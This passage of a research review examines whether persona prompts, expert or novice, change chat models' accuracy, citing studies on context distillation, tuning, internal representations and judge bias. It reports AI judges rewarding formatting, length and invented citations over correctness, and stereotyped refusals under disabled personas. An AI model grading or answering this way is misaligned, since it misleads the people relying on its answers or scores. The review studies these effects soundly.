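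Suppose a model has learned enough to answer 75 of 100 questions. No persona can supply the other 25, but that is equally true of a base model, so this limit on knowledge can't explain why an expert prompt would help a base model and not a chat-tuned one. The explanation considered here is that the default assistant already answers nearly all of the 75 correctly. If it gets 74 right, an expert prompt can add at most one more. If it gets only 60 right and an expert prompt leaves it at 60, the model knows 15 answers that the prompt fails to elicit, and some other explanation is needed.

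An overly easy test could also explain why an expert prompt doesn't help, since a model that already scores 98 percent has little room to improve. But Kassis found almost no effect from a detailed expert profile even on questions hard enough to show one.

An expert prompt scores about the same as no persona in all of these cases, so comparing the two can't tell the cases apart. Testing an unskilled persona can help, as can comparing the same prompt's effect before and after chat tuning.

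### How a prompt became the default

One of the first general assistants was a base model with a very long persona prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's input. Two of the researchers wrote these conversations without much polishing. The assistant in them was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the base model continued in the same character.

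The prompt's effect on accuracy was mixed. On two sets of Python exercises, it made the smaller models worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly. On TruthfulQA, it seemed to help the largest models a little, but Askell and colleagues mention that using examples from TruthfulQA as the prompt helped much more. So prompting those base models to play a helpful, accurate character didn't make them as accurate as they could be.

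A prompt of that length takes up space and computing time in every conversation. The researchers' solution was context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. The original model reads some text with the prompt in front and assigns probabilities to the next token. A copy reads the same text without the prompt, and training adjusts the copy until its probabilities match. In symbols, training minimizes

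L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy, C is the prompt and X is the text. D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical.

Training on the prompt as if it were another document would have a different effect from distillation. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but training it on a document containing those numbers makes such lists more likely in its output without making it predict 64 at the start of its next document. Distillation preserves the model's predictions about what follows the prompt, which an assistant needs.

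In conversation, people preferred the model with the prompt to the distilled one only about 53 percent of the time. Most of the prompt's effect had become the model's default behavior, so adding the prompt back could have helped little. This illustrates the proposed explanation, but it is limited evidence about accuracy. The raters chose the more helpful and honest reply rather than checking answers against a key, and they barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from one four times its size.

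OpenAI's InstructGPT reached a similar default by a different method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 on answers written by hired contractors, then on the contractors' rankings of its replies. For a fair comparison, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a set of examples that would get the original GPT-3 to follow instructions, and they used the best set to prompt the baseline.

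The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and to prompted GPT-3 71 percent of the time. If such preferences behave like chess ratings, an hour's work on a prompt closed about half the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT in how much people liked the replies, and people would have preferred prompted to plain GPT-3 about 70 percent of the time.

Some of the improvement was in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, without any instruction to be truthful. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The tuned model wrote more carefully by default, without needing a prompt that suggested a careful author, as a base model would have.

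Tuning also lowered some scores, including those for French-to-English translation, the task on which Reynolds and McDonell had tried their masterful translator prompt. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary next-token training into the tuning. Tuning may have erased some of the model's knowledge, or the tuned model may have used less of its remaining knowledge by default. In the second case, a better prompt might have recovered some of the lost performance.

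The same paper comes fairly close to testing one prompt before and after tuning. Following Lin and colleagues, the researchers gave both GPT-3 and InstructGPT a TruthfulQA prompt with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain. InstructGPT, the tuned model, followed this instruction better than GPT-3 and tended to decline rather than state a falsehood. The benefit came from caution, so it is little evidence of whether either model had more knowledge to offer.

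### Do unskilled personas lower accuracy?

If the default assistant is already nearly as accurate as any persona can make it, expert personas should raise accuracy only a little, and unskilled personas should lower it by more. ChatGPT's results with a math rookie persona fit this, and so does the advantage of educated over uneducated personas in *Principled Personas*.

The largest drops come from a study of social identities rather than skill. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave a June 2023 version of ChatGPT 19 identities, such as "a religious person" or "a lifelong Democrat", and tested it on 24 sets of questions. Telling the model it was "a human" made no significant difference compared with giving it no persona. Most of the 19 identities scored lower than "a human", and some scored lower than even "an average human". The physically disabled and religious personas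 lost more than 35 percent of their accuracy. The best persona, a woman, scored about the same as "a human", so some personas lowered accuracy substantially but none raised it much.

None of these identities implies a lack of skill. The model was reproducing stereotypes, often by refusing to answer. Refusals made up 58 percent of its errors as a physically disabled person, for example because such a person supposedly couldn't do the calculation. One of the three prompts also told it to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which could lead it to imagine limits. But refusals don't explain all of the errors. On college mathematics questions that it attempted under both personas, the model still scored 39 percent lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

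Gupta and colleagues tried to repair the damage by adding a suitable profession to the persona, so that the one for history questions became "a physically disabled historian". This shrank the gaps considerably, while telling the model to avoid stereotypes had little or no effect. An expert label can evidently help when something else in the prompt has made the model less accurate than usual. Similarly, the skill vector helped Karvonen's chess model far more after twenty random moves than from the standard starting position.

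Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) tested skill more directly in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They asked Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, which answer it would choose on MMLU "if you were" a given kind of expert. The model scored highest as an expert in the exact subject, lower as an expert in a neighboring subject, and lowest as an expert in an unrelated field. ChatGPT's scores followed the same order.

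For ChatGPT, the neutral personas did about as well as experts from neighboring subjects, and so better than experts from the wrong field. This is roughly the expected pattern, with a small gain for the perfect expert and a loss for an unsuitable one. For Vicuna, however, all the experts, even those with irrelevant expertise, beat the neutral personas in three of the four subjects the researchers single out. The neutral score was an average over "student", "average student", "person" and "average person", and the word "average" may have lowered it. A question with no persona would have been a better baseline.

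Salewski and colleagues also varied the persona's age. In one experiment, Vicuna repeatedly chose between two slot machines with different average payouts, ten times per game. Its winnings rose as the persona's age increased from 2 to 20, then stayed flat up to 60. In another, ChatGPT described 196 car models, and image-recognition software tried to match photographs to the descriptions. The software was right about 4 percent of the time with descriptions written as a two-year-old and 54.9 percent with those written as a twenty-year-old. Both results show that a child persona can make a chat model perform well below its level with an adult persona, but not how the default assistant compares, since every persona had an age.

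The evidence that personas can lower an assistant's accuracy comes mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the effect looks weaker in newer ones. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy dropped significantly for 42 percent of the personas Gupta and colleagues tested, compared with 80 percent for the June 2023 ChatGPT. In the school exam test by Sarapat and colleagues, reasoning models from 2026 scored about the same whether they were assigned the role of a kindergartener or a university teacher. Claude did perform much worse at coding as a librarian, but largely because some of its responses contained no code.

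This is consistent with a competent default, which requires only that expert personas don't raise the score. But when neither a professor nor a kindergartener persona changes the score, we can't tell whether the default is as good as any persona could be or the persona has no influence on the answer. A reasoning model might, for instance, work out the solution as usual and then present it in a child's voice.

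### Which roles lie near the assistant?

Researchers can also measure how much a persona changes a model internally. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open chat models play 275 roles, ranging from professionals such as accountants to ghosts. The models answered 240 questions in each role, under five different system prompts. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity during the answers to get a vector, or long list of numbers, for each role. They then compared these vectors with the one for the model's ordinary replies.

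| Model | Roles most similar to the default | Roles least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch |
| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

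Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which a set of vectors differs most. In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as consultant, analyst and reviewer. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1. The researchers had found this direction from the roles alone, so the method didn't force the default to lie near one end.

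This plausibly explains the asymmetry. The default assistant is close to a consultant and far from a fool, and there is little beyond the consultant in that direction. The models' replies also fit this explanation, because the expert prompt added a profession to the assistant without replacing it. When told to be a lawyer or a researcher, the models typically took on the job but still described themselves as AI. Qwen, playing an economist, answered a question about its origins by naming the Alibaba laboratory that developed it.

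The professional character also seems to predate chat tuning. Lu and colleagues added the direction that separates the assistant from other roles to the internal activity of two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Chat tuning may have worked largely by selecting helpful professionals whom the base model could already imitate.

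But a persona's similarity to the default assistant doesn't show how accurate it is. A poet is further from the default than a reviewer but may know as much geography. The 240 questions asked for opinions, for example about people who take credit for others' work, and had no right answers.

The study came closest to measuring accuracy when it tested a method for keeping models in character. Whenever a model's activity moved too far from the assistant end, software pushed it back to a typical level. This cut harmful replies to certain manipulative prompts by nearly 60 percent, while scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions hardly changed. Perhaps the models were already near the assistant end when they answered test questions, so there was little to correct, or perhaps a model's position along this direction has little to do with whether its answers are right. Pushing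 a model away from the assistant end by different amounts, and scoring its answers to factual questions each time, would help show which explanation is correct.

### When other personas beat the default

Even irrelevant personas sometimes outperform the default assistant, so the default isn't always as accurate as the model can be. GPT-OSS-120B solved more programming problems with each of 18 demographic personas than with a neutral prompt. Hu and colleagues tested two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, and every persona they tried, whatever its field, raised the models' ratings on reasoning, coding and science questions. The matching expert did no better than a randomly chosen persona.

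Hu and colleagues suspect that any long, structured text in the prompt sets off the kind of reasoning these models learned from R1. If so, the default was below the models' best because nothing triggered longer reasoning. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model, are closer to what we would expect if the default were already competent. Most expert personas lowered its overall rating, though the matching expert generally did better than a random one.

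If the default assistant is already as accurate as the model can be, an expert prompt should be harmless, but in the same study the loss on MMLU grew from 3.6 points with the shortest personas to 5.3 with the longest. The researchers suggest that the persona text engages the model's training in following instructions and interferes with recall. Whatever the cause, this harm could hide a small benefit from expertise. The harm can't be universal, since naming a profession hardly changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy.

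Experts matched to each question produced small gains. Niche experts did slightly better than broad ones in *Principled Personas*, and the exact-subject expert came first in the test by Salewski and colleagues. The default assistant may be a generalist, as its nearest neighbors inside the network suggest, and a specialist slightly better, or the specialty's name may equally well be a hint. In these tests, a well-chosen expert appears to improve on the default assistant by a point or two.

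### Do tuned models just ignore personas?

Comparisons between base and tuned models suggest that chat tuning did not make models unresponsive to personas in general, so that is probably not why expert prompts seldom help tuned models.

*Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gave models 15 personality descriptions, with a high, a neutral and a low version of each of five traits, such as extroverted, neither extroverted nor introverted, and introverted. The models answered interview questions and wrote essays and social media posts. GPT-4o rated each sentence for the trait on a scale from 1 to 5, and a sentence counted as accurate if its rating fell in the intended third of the scale.

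Llama-3-8B scored 0.41 as a base model and 0.65 after tuning, and Mistral-7B scored 0.41 and 0.58. A model that ignored its instructions and always wrote the same way would score about 0.33, because it would match one of the three versions of each trait. So the base models did only a little better than that, and tuning made both much better at staying in character. The true gap may be wider, since the scores leave out the many base-model sentences that GPT-4o couldn't rate.

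When GPT-4o was told to be conscientious, 99 percent of the rated sentences in its essays fit that trait. When it was told to be careless, only 31 percent fit in essays and 15 percent in social media posts. Shin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences favored socially desirable traits. If the model writes conscientiously by default, a conscientious persona is easier to follow than a careless one. This could partly explain why novice personas have so little effect on some recent models, although the test measured how sentences sounded, not whether they were true.

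A second comparison changed the model's weights instead of its prompt. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) switched off the connections in Llama-2-13B that mattered least for text written in a given persona. They then tested whether what remained would pick the answers of a character who seeks wealth:

| Method of choosing connections | Base model | Tuned model |
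|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Sparse | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Wanda, contrasting opposite personas | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| Sparse, contrasting opposite personas | 64.5% | 65.0% |

The tuned model scored higher every time, but twice by only half a point. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The safest reading is that tuning didn't remove the model's capacity for other characters. Ye and colleagues used no persona prompts in these four methods, so the results don't show how well the model responds to one.

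Neither study gave the models an expert persona. Ye and colleagues did test knowledge in Llama-3-8B. When they isolated personality types in a similar way, its MMLU score fell from 37.8 percent to 36.9 or 36.2, depending on the method. But switching off connections could by itself lower the score by a point or two, whatever the persona. The two studies make it unlikely that expert prompts fail because tuned models can't take on a character. They don't show whether taking on a character affects which facts the model gets right.

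### The experiment that would decide

The direct test would give the same expert prompts to a model before and after tuning. It needs a base model and its chat-tuned version, such as the two versions of Gemma 2 27B, and three kinds of wording:

- **Expert:** "An experienced chemist answered these questions."
- **Plain:** "Someone answered these questions."
- **Novice:** "Someone who has never studied chemistry answered these questions."

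Everything else has to stay the same. Both models should get the same layout and the same few worked examples, so that the base model attempts every question and the expert wording can't help by showing the model what the task is. The answers in the examples must be correct under all three wordings. For the main comparison, the models should choose an option immediately, and the experimenter should read their choice from the probabilities of the options. Then a persona couldn't help by prompting longer reasoning or by making answers easier for software to find. The experimenter should also fix several versions of each wording in advance and average their results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one lucky phrase.

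The explanations then predict different results:

| If this is true | Expert wording, base model | Expert wording, tuned model | Novice wording, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning made a competent answerer the default | Gain | No change | Loss |
| The base model was already competent with a plain prompt | No change | No change | Loss |
| Expert prompts only ever located the task | No change | No change | No change |
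| Tuned models ignore personas | Gain | No change | No change |
| The tuned default leaves skill unused | Gain | Gain | Loss |

The most important measurement is the accuracy gain from expert wording in the base model minus the gain in the tuned one. Suppose changing the wording turns 5 percent of answers from wrong to right and another 5 percent from right to wrong by chance alone. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.3 points for each gain and 0.45 for the difference between them, so the experiment could detect a difference of roughly one point. Both models should get the questions right perhaps half to three-quarters of the time, which leaves room for accuracy to rise or fall.

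Even then, a smaller gain from expert wording after chat tuning wouldn't prove that the new default character was responsible, because tuning changes many other things, including what the model remembers. Context distillation would allow a cleaner test. An experimenter could measure the effect of expert wording on a base model, distill into it a prompt that describes only a competent, cooperative assistant, without adding human feedback or new facts, and then measure the effect again. If the gain disappeared, the change of default would be the most likely reason.

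## Do personas change style but not knowledge?

A persona prompt does not change a model's weights, so it does not change the facts stored in them. According to the explanation considered here, a persona can change only which facts the model uses, its tone and how much it writes. An expert persona would therefore make an answer sound more expert without making it more correct.

The choice of which facts to mention lies somewhere between style and knowledge. Suppose a doctor persona leads a model to mention a drug interaction it would otherwise have omitted. The reader learns something new even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. The explanation therefore has a strict version, in which personas change only the wording, and a looser one, in which they also change what the model brings up. The evidence supports the looser version much better.

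### Deeper answers that are harder to read

The most direct measurement is in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, where GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each question without a role, as a general expert ("You are an experienced cardiologist"), and with longer role descriptions that software picked from a set of 38. The software picked either by similarity to the question or by having another model choose from a shortlist of similar roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which prompt had produced them. These are three of the six, with the average of all six:

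| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.373 |
| Role picked by similarity | 3.896 | 4.514 | 3.986 | 4.349 |
| Role picked from a shortlist | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.382 |

Picking from a shortlist raised depth by about half a standard deviation and lowered clarity by slightly more points than depth gained. Accuracy barely changed. The averages are so close that, judged by them alone, the roles would seem to have done almost nothing.

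The researchers wrote the 38 descriptions to encourage specialist framing and professional terminology, so it is unsurprising that the answers were deeper and harder to read. But the one-sentence general expert prompt produced about two-thirds of the gain in depth.

Roles raised scores slightly on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, where the shortlist method averaged 4.403, compared with 4.376 without a role. They lowered scores by about four times as much on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, where the shortlist method averaged 4.319, compared with 4.435 without a role. This makes sense if a role mostly adds caveats and structure, which are useful in advice but can make an explanation harder to follow.

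An example from Ji and colleagues suggests that greater "depth" can mean more facts, not just more jargon. They asked a model for a way to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, with code. Without a persona, the answer described a generic prediction pipeline. When they added the words "as a data scientist", the answer included an explanation of how to handle the small number of septic patients in the data. It also included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. The depth grade rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

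The model presumably knew about brain swelling in both cases, so the persona changed which knowledge it used rather than adding to it. That is far more than a change of tone. Oddly, the useful medical warning came from a data scientist persona, so the persona can't have worked simply by retrieving knowledge from the matching profession. This is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their point.

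Across the whole test, depth rose by 18 to 20 percent of the scale on four Qwen3.5 models, by 10.5 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and by 7.7 percent on GPT-5.4. It hardly changed on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama 3.3 70B. The grader was also a Qwen3.5 model, so the size of the Qwen gains is less certain, but graders from three other companies also found an increase on a sample. Depth still rose after adjusting for length, and three human annotators agreed closely with the grader about depth.

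The extra detail in persona answers is sometimes unsupported, though. Ji and colleagues sorted 321 cases in which the largest Qwen model, given a persona, had stated specifics without support. About a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people, organizations or the like. Personas seem to increase such claims mostly by making answers longer, since the effect disappeared after adjustment for length.

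### How a judge can mistake style for quality

Much of the early enthusiasm for expert personas came from ratings by AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph describing the ideal expert for each of 52,000 instructions, then answer the instruction as that expert. On a sample of 500, GPT-4 rated the expert's answer better 48.5 percent of the time and the ordinary answer better 23 percent of the time. The researchers wrote that the right prompt can "drastically" improve a model's answers.

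Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each answer and combine them in a single score. The expert answers averaged 138 words and the ordinary ones 108, which gave the expert answers an advantage on level of detail regardless of their accuracy. Xu and colleagues took the extra length as a sign of thoroughness. They also tried a fixed prompt that told GPT-3.5 to imagine being an expert in the relevant field, and those answers averaged 109 words. This suggests that the long description of the expert made the answers longer, rather than the bare idea of being one.

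Their example shows what the description of the expert may have contributed. When the instruction was to describe the structure of an atom, the expert answer mentioned the electromagnetic force and the strong nuclear force, which the ordinary answer left out. But the description had already mentioned both forces, along with the nucleus and the electron shells, so it worked rather like an outline. GPT-3.5 had written the description itself, which means no knowledge came from outside the model. A prompt to list the main points first might have worked as well without describing a physicist.

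Vaugrante and colleagues found that this same expert prompt brought hardly any benefit on questions with known answers. The two results don't conflict. The expert answers may have been more detailed, as GPT-4 judged, but detail may have had little to do with whether they were correct.

Later work shows that formatting alone can strongly sway a model acting as a judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and other formatting. On a subsample of 30 pairs, four of the five models chose the formatted answer between 73 and 97 percent of the time. Two people who judged the same pairs chose it 57 percent of the time on average. Length affected the models' choices much less than formatting did, so correcting only for word count would leave most of the bias.

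Sounding authoritative can also sway a judge. One test item in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs a plain, correct statement that nothing much happens if you leave a phone charging past 100 percent with a false one that cites an invented 2021 paper. An expert persona encourages that authoritative style. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges.

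While building a system that learns when to use a persona, Hu and colleagues had Mistral-7B grade its own answers. It rated the math persona's answer above the ordinary one in 68 of 100 comparisons. On a separate set of math questions, a stronger judge gave Mistral 9.05 out of 10 without the persona and 6.10 with it. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral had been rewarding long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were right. They then showed the judge both answers together, in both orders, and counted a win for the persona only if its answer won both times.

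A judge's "accuracy" score is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and that includes the nearly flat scores in the table above. The gains in depth are better supported, since people saw them too.

### Does a persona interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues argue that an expert persona makes it harder for a model to use what it knows. Their evidence is the MMLU loss of 3.6 to 5.3 points and results from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that an AI judge grades out of 10. On MT-Bench, long personas raised scores in writing, roleplay, reasoning, extracting information and science, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities.

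The paper proposes that a persona switches on instruction-following and thereby weakens recall, but it calls this only "a possible explanation," and a stronger claim would not be justified.

The MT-Bench half of the evidence is shaky. Each category has only ten questions, and the largest loss, 0.65 points in coding, is about the size of the margins of error the paper reports for such scores. On Mistral, expert personas lowered scores in all eight categories, including writing and roleplay, which should have been the safest.

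The paper's text reports MMLU losses in all four groups of subjects, but its main table, for Qwen2.5-7B, shows no change with the science expert (68.3 percent) or the humanities expert (63.6 percent). The whole loss in that table comes from social sciences and a group of miscellaneous subjects. Hu and colleagues had no expert for those two groups and used a persona described as a helpful assistant instead, so a claim of expertise did not cause the loss.

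With the same helpful-assistant persona, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent on social sciences. Random guessing would score about 25. A model that had merely become worse at recalling facts would drift down toward 25 and stop there, so a score below it suggests that something else had gone wrong, such as the model favoring one letter regardless of the question. (The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the four letters, so a badly written rule for finding answers in text can't be to blame.)

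Other tests don't reproduce the loss. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, gave six open models the 57 subjects of MMLU with and without an instruction to answer as an expert in the field. They too picked the most probable option. With the instruction in English, the changes were these:

| Model | No role | Expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 78.2% |
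| Qwen3-14B | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 58.9% |

If personas generally interfered with recall, the effect should have shown up here, but the largest change is a gain. Zhuang and colleagues also tested the instruction in seven other languages, and the Khmer version cut Llama3-8B's score to 33.3 percent. The model hadn't lost half its knowledge, and the same persona did no harm in English. Text that a model handles badly can make its answers much worse, whatever the text says, which may explain Llama-3.1-8B's result in the other study.

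They also found no sign that longer descriptions are always worse. In seven subjects where a simple role prompt had lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 4 to 9 percent, the most detailed description reduced the loss every time. Since they had picked those subjects for their poor results, some recovery was likely by chance.

If personas switched on an "instruction-following mode", models should also get better at following other instructions. In the test by Ji and colleagues, models given personas got much worse at obeying simple constraints. Compliance fell mostly for constraints on the body of the answer, and much less for those on its outer form, such as a fixed ending. Hu and colleagues could reply that the model was obeying the persona and neglecting the rest, but that would be competition between instructions, which needn't involve memory.

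The results on the two benchmarks might differ for a simpler reason. On MMLU, the models had to choose a letter immediately, while on MT-Bench they could write as much as they liked. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to knowledge versus style, but it could equally come from answering immediately versus answering at length. The results for their two models trained on R1's reasoning fit this explanation. Almost any persona improved those models' written reasoning, but expert personas lowered MMLU scores from 53.1 to 50.5 percent on one model and from 52.6 to 34.4 percent on the other.

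Testing the hypothesis properly would take the same factual questions and the same answer format, with several kinds of text in front:

- an expert persona
- an instruction of equal length about something else, such as the tone of the answer
- a passage of equal length that contains no instruction

If following instructions interferes with recall, the persona and the other instruction should both lower accuracy, but the passage should not. If all three lower it equally, the extra text is the cause. If only the persona lowers it, the character itself matters. Running each condition twice, once with an immediate answer and once with written reasoning, would show whether the answer format explains the split.

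*More Than Just Style* (2026) comes close to comparing a character set by a prompt with the same character trained into the model, using two personality types on small models. On ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions, prompting Llama 3B with the personalities lowered its accuracy from 82.3 percent to 78.6 and 76.6, while training them in left it at 81.8 and 82.2. Qwen 3B showed the same pattern with smaller losses. This suggests that the prompt text caused the losses rather than the character, unless the training produced a weaker personality than the prompts did.

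### If a persona can cause errors, is it really only style?

The main objection to this explanation is that unskilled personas have lowered the accuracy of several models. Style can have almost no effect on a multiple-choice score, so a persona that lowers the score must change the content of the answers. The objection therefore refutes the strict version of the explanation, in which personas change only style.

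The looser version has a good reply, which is that a persona can make a model withhold or misstate knowledge it has but can't supply knowledge it lacks. An actor who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra can play a fool who says Sydney, but playing a professor of geography won't make an actor who doesn't know the capital any more likely to say Canberra. So the fact that one persona can make a model answer wrongly doesn't show whether another could make it answer correctly.

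This reply could be used to excuse any result, so its predictions matter. If the persona suppresses the right answer, the same model should give that answer once the persona is removed, and the network should contain traces of it even while the model writes the wrong one. Joshi and colleagues found such traces in their small arithmetic networks, which seemed to compute both the true and the false answer before writing either.

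The reply holds for facts, such as the date of a treaty, but a model can also work out many answers it has never stored. A persona that makes a model reason for longer can therefore produce correct answers it wouldn't otherwise have reached, as the teacher role did for ChatGPT on the last-letter puzzle.

Personas can sometimes help with facts. Uzor and colleagues say that a persona prompt can't inject missing cultural knowledge, yet in their test of Igbo culture, Llama 3.1 8B gained between 8.1 and 12.8 points with each of ten personas. Most or all of that knowledge must already have been in the model, and the plain prompt had failed to elicit it. The professor persona produced the largest gain, but the worst persona was less than 5 points behind, so most of the gain didn't depend on the persona being a professor.

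That result shows that the explanation is incomplete. Fixed knowledge limits what any prompt can achieve, but it doesn't determine how close to that limit a model starts. To predict that expert personas won't raise accuracy, we also have to assume that the default assistant already uses nearly all of its knowledge. The two explanations from the start of this report therefore complement each other more than they compete.

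### What happens inside the network

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) examines how a persona in the prompt influences the answer of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts differed in a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student". The model gave the correct MMLU option a probability about 0.27 percentage points lower with negative labels than with positive ones, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

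To trace such effects, they collected questions that the model got right with one persona and wrong with another. They ran the model on the wrong version and replaced the activity of one component with its activity from the right version, a method known as activation patching. They then measured

Δ = change in the correct option's score − average change over all four options

so that a component counted as important if replacing it favored the correct answer over the others, and not if it raised every score equally.

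The early processing layers, which work on each token separately, mattered mainly at the persona word. The middle attention layers, which move information between tokens, mattered at later tokens. Poonia and Jain infer that the early layers build a meaning for the persona word and the attention layers carry it to where the model chooses its answer. In a 16-layer model, this happens well before the last steps, so the persona does more than restyle a finished answer.

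Poonia and Jain looked at questions where the persona had changed the outcome, so their results show how a persona can change an answer but not how often it does. On many of these questions, the model may have been so close to choosing a different answer that any small change to the prompt would have had the same effect. They also didn't test whether the correct fact was still present in the model when it chose wrongly, and a model with a billion parameters may not behave like one with hundreds of billions.

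Evidence from larger models is patchier. Zhuang and colleagues measured how uncertain Qwen3 models were about the next token at each layer. A role prompt made little difference in the first 16 layers. In later layers, the uncertainty fluctuated in the two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but stayed nearly steady in the 14-billion one. That would fit interference in weaker models, though being uncertain about the next token isn't the same as failing to recall a fact. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that personas in a small Gemma model add an immersed state and character-specific content to the default assistant across the layers.

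The best test of whether knowledge survives a persona comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. The researchers wrote two sets of false statements for each character: some the character would have believed, such as the view among Darwin's contemporaries that light waves travel through an ether, and others on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A probe trained on ordinary true and false sentences then measured how true each statement looked from the model's internal activity.

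A prompt alone made the model identify as the character every time. Internally, the character's false beliefs moved slightly toward "true" relative to other falsehoods but stayed close to them. Even when Sturgeon and colleagues trained the model on 300 in-character answers, the beliefs moved only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is a typical falsehood and 1 a typical truth. When challenged, the trained model maintained those false beliefs 14 percent of the time and true statements from the same era 65 percent of the time. It often backed down while staying in character.

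This roughly fits the "withhold or misstate" explanation. More intensive character training shifted the beliefs further, by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62 percent of the time. The result therefore applies to prompts and light training, but not to every way of creating a character. The probe may detect how plausible a sentence sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

Political personas gave a different result. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They trained truth probes on uncontroversial facts, with no persona, then used them to rate 360 statements on disputed subjects such as election integrity and climate change. The ratings leaned toward the persona's side. The persona also changed how the model's concepts related to each other more broadly. With no prompt,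 whether a word leaned liberal or conservative was unrelated to whether it leaned good or bad. With the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and the conservative persona reversed this.

So a persona can change more than tone or word choice, at least where people disagree. Kozlowski and colleagues found similar rearrangements in seven other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. But the probes may partly have measured agreement instead of truth, and the statements were ones that people dispute, so this study doesn't directly contradict the one by Sturgeon and colleagues. Together they suggest that a doctor persona would probably leave the model's representation of settled facts unchanged, as with Darwin's ether, but might change which side the model represents as true when doctors and patients disagree about a treatment.

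## What does the contrast imply for simulator theories?

Simulator theories trace a model's answers to a character it simulates. Several of these theories mainly describe base models and allow for a chat-tuned model to gain nothing from an expert prompt. The null results on chat assistants therefore don't contradict those theories, even though the results look like a failed prediction.

### What the theories claim

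*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) takes the idea of simulators and simulacra from a writer known as Janus. (McDonell and Reynolds had earlier devised the masterful translator prompt.) The model is the simulator, and the characters it produces are simulacra. The model can be compared to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who fails a chemistry exam and one who passes. The failure is evidence only about that student's chemistry. Likewise, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows that one character failed, and a different prompt might produce a character who answers correctly.

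Shanahan and colleagues add that a model doesn't commit to a single character. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't choose one at the start. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. By the same reasoning, the phrase "a masterful translator" narrows the range of people who might be speaking, rather than picking out one translator with one education.

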